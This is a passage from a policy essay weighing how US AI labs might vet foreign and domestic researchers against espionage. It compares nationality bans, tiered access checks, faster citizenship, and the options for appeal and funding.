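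However, such a rule works only if the list includes the right countries, and even then a listed government can recruit American citizens or people from unlisted countries. Michael complained about staff with "ties to China," which could include a naturalized citizen with parents in Shanghai or an American with a business there. The weapons-laboratory rule would admit both unless they were acting as agents of the Chinese government.

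Because of Title VII, a lab could not safely adopt this ban voluntarily. Congress would have to require it, or the president would have to create a formal security program.

Congress would also have to decide whether the ban covers people who already work at the labs. If it covered only new hires, the 130 researchers would keep their access, and the lab would become safer only as they left or got green cards. If it covered current staff too, the lab would have to take the work away from 130 people who already know its methods, some of whom would then look for jobs elsewhere.

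### What exclusion would cost

The evidence that Chinese-trained researchers matter to American AI is strong, but one published figure looks doubtful. Just Security cites a count by the think tank MacroPolo as showing that 72% of AI researchers educated in China now work at US institutions, which would leave only 28% for China and every other country combined. The figure may describe a narrower group, such as researchers who went abroad or those with papers at the most selective conferences.

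Sheehan and Zhuang found that 87 of 100 Chinese-trained researchers were still at American institutions after six years, which is better evidence on who stays. But those researchers were free to work on the best American models, so the study doesn't show whether they would have stayed under a ban.

If the invented lab's 120 Chinese visa holders behaved like the people in that study, ten of whom moved to Chinese companies or universities, about 12 would do the same over six years. If a ban drove half of the 120 to Chinese organizations, those organizations would gain 60 people who know the lab's methods. Supporters of a ban could answer that this loss would happen only once, whereas spies who stay at the lab can keep passing on its newest work. Which loss is larger depends on how many spies there are, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

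China would probably try to hire people whom American labs turned away. According to Just Security, Beijing uses programs such as Qiming to recruit people from abroad, including top researchers with no connection to China. President Xi Jinping has set a national goal of gaining a competitive advantage in talent by 2035. British or Indian researchers who lost access under a bar on all foreign persons could therefore get offers, though many would presumably prefer to work in London or Toronto.

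Evidence on how researchers react to restrictions is mostly anecdotal. After the OpenAI arrest, employees there discussed whether the Trump administration would press the company to stop hiring foreign nationals. *Silicon Valley's New Red Scare* quotes posts from online forums for Chinese nationals. One doctoral student in AI had waited more than 130 days for a visa and could not postpone the degree again. A machine-learning engineer in the Bay Area who does no core AI research wrote of "feeling panicked." The posts show that some people are frightened, but they can't be used to estimate how many leave, and people who are coping well have less reason to post.

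Katrina Mulligan, a senior member of OpenAI's national security team, said in April 2026 that only half of the world's 300 top AI researchers were American. OpenAI wants to keep hiring the non-Americans, so she has an interest in the argument. But if her estimate is roughly right, a lab that hired only citizens would rule out about half of these researchers, while its competitors abroad would not.

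### Listed statuses, then a judgment of each person

Another design would combine the port and nuclear rules. An agency would list the immigration statuses it accepts, and a reviewer would then judge each eligible person individually. Applicants and employers could see from the list who is eligible before applying, and the reviewer would consider things a visa can't show, such as debts, lies on a résumé or payments from a foreign ministry.

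The arms-export rules offer one possible standard for the second stage. Section 126.18 of those rules, like the dual-use exemption for foreign offices, lets some employers screen staff for "substantive contacts" with certain countries. According to Just Security, such contacts include regular trips to one of those countries, business or money ties there, keeping in touch with its citizens or agents, and other conduct that suggests a risk.

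Read literally, keeping in touch with citizens would cover even a Chinese engineer who phones her mother, so a reviewer has to ask what kind of contact it is and whether the person disclosed it. Alfozan had said on a podcast in September 2026 that he and other Saudis in Silicon Valley advised organizations in Saudi Arabia, including its social insurance agency. A review of his contacts would probably have found this, but it is less clear what the reviewer should have done about it, since advising a social insurance agency is legal and he spoke about it openly.

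The main objection is that even a fairly accurate check refuses many more honest people than spies. Suppose, for illustration, that one of the lab's 1,000 researchers would steal the model weights, and that the check catches half of such people and wrongly refuses 2% of everyone else. It would refuse about 20 honest researchers and still have an even chance of missing the thief. Newcomers would probably be overrepresented among those 20, because reviewers can confirm less about their past.

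It would also need many skilled reviewers. Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who now runs a risk-management company, told Reuters that demand for people with this kind of experience exceeds supply.

A list of eligible immigration statuses would add little to security at a lab. The list used for ports would mostly exclude recent graduates, who would become eligible as soon as they got H-1B status. TSA wanted to be sure that someone would return each card, but a lab can end a person's access in seconds. A lab could drop the list, vet everyone who needs sensitive access, and use visa dates only as a reminder to recheck their status.

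### More checks for more access

Writing in Just Security, Khawam and Schnabel propose three levels of employee vetting, based on how much harm a person's access could do. The government already grades its own jobs by potential harm.

| Access | Who has it | Proposed check |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Most of the lab's employees | Immigration status, and a search of lists of restricted people |
| Sensitive | People who query unreleased models, or who test whether models can help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons | A review of substantive contacts with certain countries |
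| Most sensitive | The few who could move model weights or switch off a model's safeguards | A detailed questionnaire, continuous vetting, and criteria adapted from the government's guidelines for security clearances |

The clearance guidelines cover foreign influence, preference for another country and money problems. The SL5 Task Force, which is writing a security standard for AI labs, has proposed more checks for people with more access.

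This design has the best numbers of the four. If only 50 people could copy the weights, the lab could investigate all of them thoroughly. With the same invented error rate as before, it would wrongly refuse about one honest person instead of 20. The other 950 would have less intrusive checks, and most foreign employees could start work without a long wait. The design also fits how labs already separate their buildings and projects.

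But an employee's formal access can differ from their opportunity to spy. Alfozan had a mid-level job and, according to the Justice Department, no authority to enter the executive conference room or take part in meetings there. He might have been in the lowest tier, or the middle one if he used unreleased models. The device that prosecutors accuse him of hiding would have recorded executives discussing research and product plans without any access to the weights. A lab that spent its whole vetting budget on the top tier would have to rely on locks and cameras to prevent this kind of spying.

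The middle tier could also become very large. Many researchers at a leading lab regularly use unreleased models, so the contacts review might cover most of the research staff. A lab could limit the tier to people who test dangerous abilities or use models without the normal safeguards, but then it would need to know exactly what access each person has. People change projects often, so the lab would also have to check them before they moved to a more sensitive one.

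Khawam and Schnabel wrote mainly about foreign employees, because export law makes labs consider them. Their reason for the top tier also applies to citizens, who can copy weights just as easily. A lab that gave everyone in that tier the same questionnaire and monitoring would also be harder to accuse of discrimination. An American-born engineer with large gambling debts might then get more attention than a Chinese colleague who has settled in California with her family, which seems right.

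Executives belong in the top tier too. Ma reports that Jensen Huang lost his position as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 after admitting to an affair with a woman whom US officials suspect of spying for China. China denies any espionage, and Nvidia's board doesn't think company secrets were compromised. Checks on visa holders would not have applied to him. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, recommends teaching executives the warning signs, such as a relationship that moves unusually fast or a new friend who keeps asking about sensitive business.

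Continuous vetting works much better if employees report such approaches. A Chinese researcher whose cousin suddenly asks about her work is unlikely to tell her employer if she expects to lose her access, and perhaps her visa, as a result. A lab could promise that an honest report will not by itself count against her. A nationality ban makes that promise harder to believe, because foreign staff learn from it that their connections matter more than their behavior.

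### Faster citizenship

At an event on Capitol Hill in April 2026, Mulligan called foreign AI workers a "national strategic asset" and asked for an "accelerated pathway to citizenship" for them. Citizenship would make these researchers less dependent on an employer or a visa officer and give them a stronger reason to stay. It would also remove the need for export licences. And because agencies generally grant security clearances only to citizens, it would let the government investigate some of these researchers as thoroughly as its own staff.

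But citizenship would not stop a foreign government from pressuring a researcher's relatives. According to his lawyer, Alfozan was about to naturalize when the FBI arrested him. A faster route to citizenship would therefore be safer if it included the kind of individual investigation Khawam and Schnabel want for the top tier.

For many Chinese and Indian researchers, the longest wait is probably for the green card, because of annual limits by country of birth. Speeding up green cards would help researchers still in that queue, but shortening the usual five years between green card and citizenship would not. A green card would be enough to exempt them from the export rules and the weapons-laboratory ban. They would still need to naturalize mainly for clearances and citizens-only jobs.

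If Congress shortened the wait to two years, officials would also know less about a researcher when they made a decision that is hard to reverse. A researcher who has spent eight years in the US has left eight years of records that a vetting officer can check.

### Who would decide and who would pay

| Design | Who would decide | Who would probably pay | What a refused employee could contest |
|---|---|---|---|
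| Bar on foreign persons | Congress or the Commerce Department | The lab, mainly through lost work | Whether she really is a foreign person |
| Bar on visa holders from designated countries | Whoever writes the list, and any official who can grant waivers | The lab, mainly through lost work | Her recorded nationality or status |
| Listed statuses, then individual judgment | An agency for the list; the lab or an agency for the judgment | The lab, if Congress copied the nuclear rule | Her recorded status and the judgment |
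| Checks scaled to access | The lab, perhaps on the government's advice | The lab for its own checks, and taxpayers for federal searches | The judgment, if the lab or Congress creates an appeal |

Labs know best which employees can access the model weights, so they are well placed to assign people to tiers. They are less able to judge whether someone is a spy, because they lack the government's files, and they may not want to lose a star researcher just before a model release. Reddie (2026) makes a similar point in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* about the companies' control over who uses their models. He argues that firms have become gatekeepers for strategically important technology, although their commercial incentives don't always match the public interest.

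The government has records it can use to vet foreign staff, but its agencies are badly coordinated. The president's June memorandum was not sent to the Commerce Department, which runs dual-use export licensing. An intelligence agency could therefore tell a lab that a Chinese engineer seemed safe, and Commerce could still require a licence for her or refuse it. The FBI director did receive the memorandum, but the FBI isn't one of the agencies responsible for the partnerships, even though it already checks people for the select-agent program. Clayton's new group might get the departments to agree on one answer.

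The memorandum provides no money, and its instructions are "subject to the availability of appropriations." The leading labs can afford their part. Most counterintelligence jobs at AI companies pay between $200,000 and $500,000 a year, so Anthropic's 33 hires in 2026 would cost roughly $7 million to $17 million a year in salaries. A startup with 40 employees could not match that. If the government wants small companies to meet the same standard, it will probably have to do much of the vetting for them.

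### How a refused employee could appeal

If a lab turned down a researcher on the government's private advice, the memorandum would give her no right she could enforce against the government. The lab might not know why the agency advised against her, in which case it couldn't explain the decision. The agency and the lab could also each say the other was responsible.

She might sue the lab for discrimination. Advice under a voluntary partnership doesn't appear to require anything, so it would probably not protect the lab as a federal rule would. The White House AI accord that six companies signed on September 29 has the same limitation because its commitments are voluntary, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*. A lab could still defend itself by showing that it judged her conduct, not her citizenship, but it might need the agency's evidence to do so.

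The older programs offer better models. At nuclear plants, managers who weren't involved in the decision review it. That would work for most disputes at a lab, such as those over a job that reviewers couldn't confirm or a debt that the worker has since repaid. When the reason for the decision is classified, a judge with a clearance could read the evidence in private, as in the port program. Congress would have to create that kind of review, because a lab can't give a judge classified evidence on its own.

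Any appeal also has to be quick, because a visa holder who loses her job may soon have to leave the country. A lab could avoid most of the harm by keeping her employed on less sensitive work until the review is over. That would be easiest under the tiered design, where a worker who is refused one level of access can still have access to the levels below it.
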